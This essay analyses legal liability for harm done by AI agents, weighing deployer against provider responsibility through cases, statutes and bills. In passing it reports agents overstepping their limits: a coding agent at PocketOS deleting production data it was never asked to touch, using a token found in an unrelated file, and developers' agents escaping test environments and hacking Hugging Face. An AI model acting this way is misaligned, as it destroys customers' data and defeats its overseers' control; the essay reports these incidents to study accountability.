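The deployer chooses the agent's task and the systems it can reach. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent edit its customer database and tells it to merge duplicate records. The agent wrongly combines two separate entries and erases one customer's history. Hennis accepts that the developer is responsible for the merging logic if it was faulty. But the team granted access without a review step and gave an untested instruction, and "none of that sits in the developer's code". Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, argues more bluntly that whatever a company's AI system does, "a human created the conditions" for it.

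The deployer also knows what is at stake. It can tell a live database from a test copy and a routine payment from a ruinous one, which the provider normally cannot. Official security advice reflects this. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the precautions organisations should take when they adopt agents: give them only the access they need, monitor them closely, introduce them in phases and require human approval for high-risk actions. A deployer can do nearly all of this without the provider's help, and revoking an access token usually costs less than retraining a model.

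The best argument for holding the deployer responsible is probably that it profits from using the agent. A firm that replaces its booking clerks with an agent saves their wages. If the firm had to pay for the clerks' mistakes but not for the agent's, it could also shed liability by automating, and its customers would lose a right to compensation because of a staffing decision they knew nothing about. This argument does not depend on the deployer having been careless, only on the principle that automation should leave customers no worse off.

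The injured person has usually dealt only with the deployer. A traveller knows which airline sold the ticket but has no reason to know whose model answered the question about refunds. Making the traveller claim against the software company would add cost and delay, and the airline is better placed to pursue its supplier.

Finally, a provider sells the same model to a novelist, a hospital and a car rental firm. If it were responsible for every use, it would have to examine each one, which would mean reading its customers' data and vetoing their plans, and few customers would want that. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act is based partly on the same reasoning. The US bill would shield developers who disclose enough about their models from some claims over professionals' use of AI.

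### What officials have said

#### Andrew Ferguson

One of the clearest official statements of this view came from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Ferguson argued that when a tool carries out its user's instructions, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that when AI companies had described systems slipping out of human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed instructions.

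Ferguson was talking about AI companies, although Zweifel-Keegan's column for privacy professionals, *A view from DC*, presented his remarks under the headline "The FTC says your company's agents are your problem". He spoke after a summer in which developers' own agents had escaped their test environments. Days later, reports confirmed that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In such incidents the developer is also the deployer, so Ferguson did not have to choose between a vendor and its customer. Hennis notes that Reuters read the remarks as aimed at developers, but he extends them to deployers, arguing that a deployer's own staff often give the instructions.

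Ferguson's comparison also omits the hardest case, in which a tool does something nobody told it to do. By Crane's account, nobody told the agent at PocketOS to delete anything. If a power saw starts by itself, people ask about the saw and its maker. Brinsa answers that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access, and that software does not supply its own power. That is a fair point about the token, but it doesn't explain why the model tried a deletion.

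An older opinion by Ferguson supports deployers' critics more directly. In September 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa's summary, he argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Ferguson's position is close to the argument that a general-purpose supplier cannot police every use, but the Rytr case concerned dishonest users, and a company whose agent erases its own database has not tried to deceive anyone. On the day of his dissent, Ferguson also backed a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. He would therefore hold a vendor to its own advertising, which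 matters to a customer who relied on advertised guardrails.

Brinsa points out that none of these remarks is a rule. The FTC also polices unfair and deceptive practices, which is different from deciding which of two companies pays for lost data.

#### The UK regulators

*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual consumers. It is a joint statement by four UK regulators, published on 30 October through their shared body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The four are the communications regulator Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO).

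With a personal agent, there is often no deploying business. A company such as Meta builds the agent and offers it directly to the public, so the duties fall largely on the seller. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reads the statement as a reminder that the law applies "not least to those offering them to consumers". The regulators' later publications support this reading. In a November letter to ministers, the DRCF (2026) set out its expectations of firms bringing personal agents to market. When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that consumers must be given clear information about such products and fair terms. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

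Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the ICO made enquiries with the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and with the UK's AI Security Institute, about recent tests of agents. Neely also quotes an ICO director as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", but stresses that these were only enquiries and that the ICO had found nobody in breach.

Earlier British work gives deployers more to do. In a March paper, the DRCF described agentic AI as "a shift from AI as a tool, to AI as an agent", which is almost the opposite of Ferguson's language, but its practical advice was similar. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the paper's themes included keeping auditable records, giving agents data only on a need-to-know basis, as with employees, and ensuring that humans are genuinely involved in significant decisions. Calling the software an agent rather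 than a tool seems to make little difference to who must supervise it. Lewis Silkin also notes that the paper did not cover contractual issues.

#### Singapore's framework

Of these official sources, Singapore's comes closest to the deployer view. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It advises them to choose suitable tasks, limit each agent's access to tools and data, set points at which a person must approve an action, and test the agent before use. Under this guidance, deploying organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do.

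Even so, the framework does not make deployers solely responsible. It recognises that model developers, system providers and tool suppliers each control part of the result, and advises deployers to divide the duties in their contracts. A large bank can follow that advice, but a small company that accepted its vendor's terms by clicking a button mostly cannot.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open". Supporters of deployer responsibility most often cite a small Canadian case about a chatbot that only answered questions.

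After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that he could travel first and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduced fare for travel that had already taken place. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the refund within days and did not get it. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered him a $200 coupon, which he turned down.

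Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

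Rivers then applied the ordinary rules of negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by relying on a careless false statement. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer because he had no reason to think one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

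The reasoning is persuasive, but the decision has limited weight. It does not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the software was probably older. Nobody asked the tribunal to decide whether a supplier should reimburse the airline. The case therefore supports the claim that a deployer must answer to its customer, but leaves open who should ultimately bear the cost.

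It also helps less when an agent acts than when it speaks. Moffatt's loss was purely economic, and he recovered it because negligent misrepresentation is an established exception to the usual limit on recovering such losses. The car rental firms that lost their bookings had not relied on a false answer, so they would need another way around that limit.

The principle that a company answers for its computer's errors is older than chatbots. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed car policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. The court reasoned that a computer does only what its human programmers direct, so the error was the company's own. This reasoning works well when the company wrote the program or gave it exact rules, but it is less convincing when the company deploys a model that another company trained.

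### What California's AB 316 does

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. In a typical chain, that means the provider, the integrator and the deployer, although commentators sometimes describe it as a law against deployers who blame their software.

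The statute removes one defence and creates no new claim. The claimant still has to prove every element of negligence, product liability or any other claim they bring. Defendants keep their other affirmative defences, such as that the claimant accepted the risk. They may also present evidence about causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm, and argue that someone else was at fault.

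Suppose a rental firm sued in California over a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The deployer, the maker of the coding tool and the model provider could not defend themselves by saying that the agent acted on its own. The deployer could still argue that the tool's guardrails had failed, and the toolmaker could reply that the deployer had left a powerful token within the agent's reach. The statute does not seem to cover a cloud host that neither developed, modified nor used the agent. Such a host could still blame a "rogue customer AI", but this would help it little unless it showed that the customer was at fault.

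The exception for foreseeability may cause trouble, because a deployer might argue that it could not have expected the agent to search an unrelated file for a token and use it. That argument comes close to saying that the agent acted autonomously, but in terms the statute allows. Whether it succeeds may depend on how often agents have done such things before, since widely known behaviour is harder for any defendant to call unforeseeable.

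AB 316 thus supports part of the deployer view, because it prevents a company from treating its software as an independent wrongdoer, but it does not single out the deployer.

### The employer analogy

The oldest legal argument for this view draws on *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the rule that employers are liable for torts their employees commit in the course of the job. The employer has to pay even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. Courts justify the rule on the grounds that the employer directs the work, profits from it and can insure against mistakes, while the employee can rarely pay. An AI agent can never pay, so that last reason is even stronger in its case.

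Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to AI systems because an employer is liable only if its employee breached a duty of care. An AI system is not a legal person and may owe no duties to anyone. If so, its actions are not torts, however harmful, and the deploying organisation cannot be vicariously liable for them.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, reaches the deployer by a different route. It treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in ways that nobody anticipated. But people who use instruments are generally liable only for their own carelessness. A customer injured by an AI agent would have to show that the deployer had set it up or supervised it badly, whereas one injured by a careless clerk would not have to show any fault by the employer. Automation would therefore leave the customer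 worse off, which the law should prevent according to the argument from profit.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed a way to close this gap. Courts would compare what the AI did with what a reasonable person doing the same job would have done, and hold the company behind it responsible if the AI fell short. They would not need to decide whether software has duties or intentions. The law on animals offers another precedent, since keepers have long had to pay for some of the harm their animals do, even though an animal cannot be negligent. Traditionally, a person who kept a wolf paid for any injury it caused, while a dog's owner paid only if they already knew the dog was dangerous. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, and to hold whoever controls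 the agent liable. A court could adopt either idea, but it would be extending the law.

Comparing an AI agent to a worker does not always favour the vendor. A company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness, and an agent that a vendor trained, can update remotely and supplies to thousands of firms resembles a contractor's worker in some ways. When one business lends a worker to another, courts often ask which of them controlled the work at the time. With an AI agent, the deployer controls the task and the access, while the vendor shapes how the agent carries out the task, so the comparison does not settle which of them is responsible.

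Employers can escape liability when an employee pursues his own business instead of the employer's, so a deployer's liability may also depend on what counts as part of the agent's job. An agent that deletes a storage volume to fix a login problem is doing its job badly, and an employer would be liable for a clerk who did the same. An agent that breaks into an unrelated company's network is harder to classify. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks that the law can handle many mistakes by agents, and that the harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control". In California, AB 316 would probably stop a deployer from using the agent's independence alone as a defence.

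### Deployers that cannot inspect the model

The view is least convincing when the deployer is small and the fault lies in the model. PocketOS could have kept its token elsewhere, but it could not have examined Claude Opus 4.6 for a tendency to delete things, or corrected that tendency if it had found one. SmarterArticles raises a similar worry about employees whom companies name as the "owners" of agents. They may take the blame for software that somebody else built and that they "had little power to stop". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A small business that buys an agent from a large vendor can be in much the same position.

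Trent's own argument gives a reason to doubt this view. He observes that a company using older software specified both the goal and the method, whereas with an agent it often specifies only the goal. He concludes that the company must supervise more closely, which is sensible advice. But when the problem is a method that came from the model, part of the explanation lies with whoever trained it.

A rule that held only deployers liable would also weaken the provider's reasons to fix defects that all its customers share, because the provider would lose some sales and goodwill but owe nothing for the damage. Deployers can protect their own systems but cannot repair the model, so thousands of companies would each have to build the same safeguard.

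Supporters reply that lost sales are a powerful incentive for vendors. If deployers know they will have to pay, they will choose safer vendors, their insurers will ask which agents they use, and vendors will compete on safety. A company that cannot find an agent it trusts can decline to connect one, or can give one read-only access to its records. This reply is strongest on the decision to connect, because no provider forces a customer to connect an agent to its only database.

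This view is weaker on the choice of vendor. A buyer needs to know how often each agent does serious damage in work like its own, and small companies rarely have such figures. Crane had chosen a leading model and still could not tell how it would behave. Contract terms give little guidance when nearly every vendor caps its liability, and private arbitration keeps many failures from becoming public. Declining to connect an agent works only if the company knows what it is connecting. PocketOS did not know that its token could delete storage, and never meant the agent to have the token.

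The deployer's customers are in an even weaker position, since they choose neither the agent nor what it can access. Making the deployer compensate them gives them a defendant they can identify. If the deployer could then recover part of the money from its vendor, the vendor would again have a reason to fix defects that affect many deployers, but the liability caps in standard contracts largely block that recovery.

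## The view that the AI provider should answer

People who want the provider to pay start from the fact that PocketOS could have secured its tokens but could not have retrained the model. They think the company behind an AI agent should bear the loss when the agent does something its user never asked for, and should not be able to use its standard terms to shift that loss to the customer.

People who hold this view mean different companies by "AI provider". Some mean the firm that trained the model, which in the PocketOS case was Anthropic. Others also include integrators such as Anysphere, as several US bills do by defining "developer" broadly. Arguments about training apply mainly to the firm that trained the model, while arguments about advertising and approval steps often fit integrators better.

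### The case for provider responsibility

A provider can test a model in thousands of mock cloud accounts before release, train it not to delete things as a shortcut, and send a correction to every customer at once. It also decides when to replace one version with another, so an agent that a deployer tested carefully in March may behave differently in April even though the deployer changed nothing.

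The provider can also see failures that are too rare for any one customer to notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent attempts a destructive command nobody asked for once in 100,000 tasks. A company that gives it 2,000 tasks a year has about a 2% chance of seeing this in a given year. To be 95% sure from testing that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 test runs without a failure, which is 150 years of its normal use. If the provider's customers together run ten million tasks a day, the same behaviour occurs about 100 times a day.

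The provider still has to recognise the harm. In its records, a deletion that ruins a customer may look just like one the customer wanted, and some business contracts restrict what the provider can store or read. In practice, it may learn of harm mostly from complaints, but it receives complaints from all its customers. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), makes a similar point about agents that break into computer systems. He argues that after the second or third incident, AI companies can no longer claim they did not know their products could do this.

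The best-known of those incidents came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it had no customer to dispute the blame with.

Vendors also encourage customers to make the connections that later go wrong. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol to let models connect to other companies' systems, and Railway was promoting that standard the day before the PocketOS deletion. Anysphere advertised guardrails for production environments. A vendor that markets an agent this way should expect customers to run it where it could reach live databases, though it may not expect them to leave a token with full permissions in an unrelated file.

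The oldest argument is that the provider is better able to absorb the loss. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of California's supreme court wrote that an injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its buyers. If 100 of a provider's million customers each lost $250,000 in a year to deletions they hadn't requested, compensating them all would cost $25 million. That is about $2 a month per customer, which would add only about 1% to a $200 monthly subscription.

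Traynor did not take the argument this far. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), he wrote the court's opinion allowing a haulier whose new truck bounced violently to recover lost profits, because the manufacturer had broken an express warranty. He refused to base the award on strict liability because he thought a manufacturer should not have to cover a customer's business risks unless it had agreed to. AI losses may also be harder to spread than losses from exploding bottles. All the customers share the same model, so one bad update could harm thousands of them in the same week, and $2 a month would not cover their losses.

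### Support from the Treasury and from campaigners

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is probably the most prominent supporter of developer liability in the US government. Stanciuc reports that in September 2026 he told Congress AI would be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, takes a similar position. Bessent and Sacks both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

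But existing law often does not make the creators pay. When the customer is a business, the contract usually caps what the vendor owes, and tort law often does not compensate purely financial losses. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers. For Bessent's principle to cover a case like PocketOS, Congress will probably have to pass the kind of law that he and Sacks consider unnecessary.

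In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, accuses frontier developers of using their business contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms and startups, which "have little ability to test or fix the underlying model". The liability caps and indemnities in the developers' standard terms mostly support this claim, OpenAI's more than Anthropic's. However, some of the smaller firms pass the risk on to their own customers. Anysphere, which buys models from larger companies, protects itself just as strongly in its customer terms.

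### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) is the fullest attempt to turn this view into US law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it at the end of September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue in federal court. It has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

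The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines its terms very broadly. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which covers Anthropic and Anysphere. An AI system includes software that facilitates actions by machine learning or by "other algorithmic or computational methods". That describes most software and might include Railway's deletion API.

#### Four routes to the developer

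Section 101 lists four ways to hold a developer liable.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Possible use in a case like PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm | The product could have paused before any destructive command |
| Careless instructions or warnings | The developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and reasonable warnings would have reduced it | Depends on what each developer knew about earlier deletions |
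| Broken express warranty | The product did not match a material statement about it, and this caused the harm | Cursor's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" |
| Defective product (strict liability) | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold, and the defect caused the harm | The model tried to delete data when nobody had asked it to |

The first three resemble claims that already exist in most US states. Under the fourth, the developer is liable even if it took all possible care and never had a contract with the claimant. Foreseeable misuse does not defeat the claim, because the product must be safe enough for the uses and misuses the developer could reasonably foresee.

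The definition of "design" may matter as much as any of the four routes because it includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A provider could not defend itself by saying that nobody designed the model to delete databases. The court could also infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and this one did not result solely from other causes. That would help a claimant without access to the provider's training records, but the parties would still argue about whether unrequested deletions ordinarily result from bad models or from careless permissions.

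A claimant who alleges a defective design normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill attaches this requirement to claims of careless design, but it is unclear whether it also applies to strict liability claims. If the requirement does not apply to them, the courts will have to decide for themselves when a model that sometimes makes mistakes is "defective". Their answer would matter a great deal because every model sometimes makes mistakes.

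#### When the deployer is liable

Under section 102, a deployer is liable as if it were a developer only if it makes a "substantial modification" to the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product contrary to its intended use and the misuse causes the harm. Section 3 defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters what the product is for or how it works.

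A use that the developer intended is neither of these. If the developer never specified an intended use, the court infers one from the developer's target market and how it distributed the product. Customers would therefore be able to use marketing as evidence, and providers would be encouraged to write long lists of uses they do not intend.

PocketOS would probably not be liable under either provision. Cursor is meant for running a coding agent on a programmer's computer, and leaving a token in a file does not change Cursor. PocketOS was arguably careless, but section 102 covers only deliberate changes and intentional misuse.

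Under section 302, the court must dismiss the deployer at its request if the developer is before the court and able to pay, and the deployer is not liable under section 102. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer can be held liable for whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer may then seek reimbursement from the developer, although an insolvent developer is unlikely to be able to pay.

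A small company could therefore face very different risks depending on whose model it chose. With a large American provider, it could leave the case early. With a model from a bankrupt startup, or from a foreign laboratory that no US court can reach, it could be strictly liable for a defect it could not have found. To reduce the risk from foreign developers, the bill would require them to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers, but that does not guarantee that they will pay.

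#### Limits on contract terms

Section 201 would make some common contract terms unenforceable. A developer's contract with a deployer could not waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the AI system causes. The ban also covers liability under state law. The bill does not define "unreasonably", but a cap of $2,400 on a loss of $250,000 looks vulnerable, while a negotiated cap of several million dollars between two large companies might survive. The ban on ruling out a forum might also apply to mandatory arbitration, but the Supreme Court has generally required Congress to be clear when it overrides the federal law that protects arbitration agreements.

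#### Who could sue over a deleted database

Suppose the bill had passed, and a traveller arrived to find her rental booking gone and paid $400 more for another car. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so she would avoid the usual limit on claims for pure economic loss. She could sue Anthropic and Anysphere, and PocketOS could ask the court to dismiss it from the case. Few people would sue over $400, but the bill allows class actions.

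The companies that lost the most are in a weaker position. Section 301 gives the right to sue to the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but does not mention companies. Other parts of the bill suggest that its drafters wanted to protect businesses too, since the heading of section 101 refers to "harm to business or consumer" and the definition of a claimant includes corporations. A court might rely on those passages to read section 301 as covering companies. However, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's own summary of the bill, gives the same list of claimants as section 301.

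The omission may reflect what prompted the bill. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin talks about protecting children online and about profit being put ahead of chatbot users' safety. The sponsors seem to have had grieving parents in mind, rather than businesses such as a car rental firm left with an empty booking system.

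PocketOS might therefore gain more from section 201 than from the new right to sue. It could bring an ordinary contract claim against Anysphere under state law and argue that the bill had made Anysphere's cap unenforceable. The bill would apply to any suit filed under it after enactment, even over earlier harm, so the date of the deletion would not stop PocketOS from relying on it, though it is less certain whether this rule also covers a state-law contract claim. National Law Review counts the retroactivity among the bill's shortcomings, with some reason, because providers set their past prices assuming their caps would hold.

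### Other US proposals

Parts of the AI LEAD Act reappeared in a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. The draft would also hold developers liable for defective designs and unreasonably dangerous products, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026). The proposals from the autumn are mostly about agents that attack or injure outsiders.

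Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October 2026. It would amend the main US hacking law, which requires proof of intent and so fits agents poorly. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (Chinese for "US senators push AI agent liability bill to prevent malicious automated attacks"), describes the bill's standards for operators and developers. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

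Hawley complains that AI executives admit their products are out of control and then add, "But we're not responsible for it," LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He is ready to write new rules, which puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If "third parties" means people outside the contract, the draft could help the rental firms but would do little for PocketOS. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer,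 would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute's model bill has the strictest standard and the narrowest reach. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect. The bill exempts deployers and integrators and voids any contract that makes others indemnify a frontier developer. It covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below that threshold.

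| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what harm | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Injury, property damage, financial and reputational loss, distress | Negligence, broken warranty or strict liability for defects | Introduced September 2025, not law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Hacking by agents | Knowledge for operators; missing safeguards plus actual or expected knowledge for developers | Announced October 2026, not law |
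| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties | Liability despite reasonable care | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Unintended actions against third parties | Not limited to actions the developer intended | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers only | Catastrophes | Strict liability, no proof of defect | Model text, published July 2026 |

Reports disagree about whether the Hawley-Murphy bill has been introduced. LaCasse writes that the senators announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they have introduced it.

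None of these proposals is a good fit for an ordinary business customer whose agent wipes a database. The Institute's bill covers only catastrophes, and a deletion made with a valid token may not count as hacking. The drafts that protect third parties leave the customer to rely on its contract, which only the AI LEAD Act addresses directly.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States and already has a law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to cover earlier products, so the version of Claude that deleted PocketOS's data in April would fall outside the new rules.

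Article 4 of the directive settles whether software is a product by including it in the definition. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. They also name providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. To decide this, the court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release, and its likely interaction with other products. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

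Makers of components are liable too. If an integrator builds a medical assistant on another company's model, and a defect in the model makes the assistant dangerous, an injured patient can sue either company. The model's provider has a defence if the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions. Neither company can exclude or limit its liability to the patient by contract.

Because outsiders cannot see inside a model, the rules on evidence help claimants prove their case. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. When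 technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage, the claimant only has to show that it is likely for the court to presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

For a loss like PocketOS's, though, the directive offers almost nothing. Only natural persons can claim compensation, which rules out PocketOS and any rental firm that is a company. The list of compensable harms is also short:

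- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

A sole trader is a natural person but could not claim for lost business records. The stranded traveller could not claim for her $400, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss. A parent whose personal agent erased the family's photographs could claim, although the loss might be small if a free backup existed. The directive therefore offers strong protection when an agent injures someone, for instance by changing a patient's dose, but very little when it costs a company money.

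Another EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped companies more. It would have made evidence easier to obtain and causation easier to prove in some negligence claims, including claims by businesses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A European company that loses its database now has to rely on its contract and its country's general law.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

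Some claimants have sued vendors under existing law. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's screening software turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

US employment discrimination laws define employers to include their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it their traditional task of deciding whom to reject. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet or an email program, which employers might use while making the decision themselves. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged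 40 and over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

The reasoning gives some support to provider liability, since Workday could not get the case dismissed by arguing that its customers made the hiring decisions. But the claim depends on a statute that mentions agents, and a company that loses its database has no equivalent law to invoke. Workday also sold a finished product for a specific task, while the maker of a general-purpose model underneath such a product would be one step further removed from the customer's decisions.

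### Objections to provider liability

#### Overdeterrence

Critics of the AI LEAD Act argue that it would make AI companies too cautious. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, warns that the bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The economic argument is that a provider collects a $200 subscription while its customers keep most of the benefit. If the provider had to pay for all the harm, it might withdraw an agent that does far more good than damage.

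Liability can drive useful products away. In the 1980s several American vaccine makers left the market as lawsuits mounted. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. An industry can therefore spread its losses through prices without a lawsuit over each one, although nobody has set up such a fund for AI agents.

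Supporters can reply that providers would raise their prices to reflect the harm, and that customers who find the product worth the higher price would still buy it. Providers can also often reduce their exposure without withdrawing a product, for example by making an agent ask before it destroys data, which takes a user a few seconds. This second reply is convincing for irreversible actions, which are fairly few, but less so for the subtle errors an agent may make in thousands of routine records, where asking every time would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The risk of overdeterrence is therefore a better argument for limiting strict liability to certain kinds of harm than for leaving providers' liability caps as they are.

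#### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then cannot correct the copies, watch for failures or stop someone from removing the safeguards. Many publish for free, so they cannot spread a loss through their prices. Most of the case for provider liability therefore does not apply to these developers. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say improve defence and transparency. Heavy liability could have much the same effect as a ban.

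The proposals treat these developers differently. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the product's defects. The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption. Under it, a developer escapes strict liability for harm caused "solely" by a substantial modification, so it could remain liable if an original flaw contributed even slightly. The Future of Life Institute would hold developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they release the weights.

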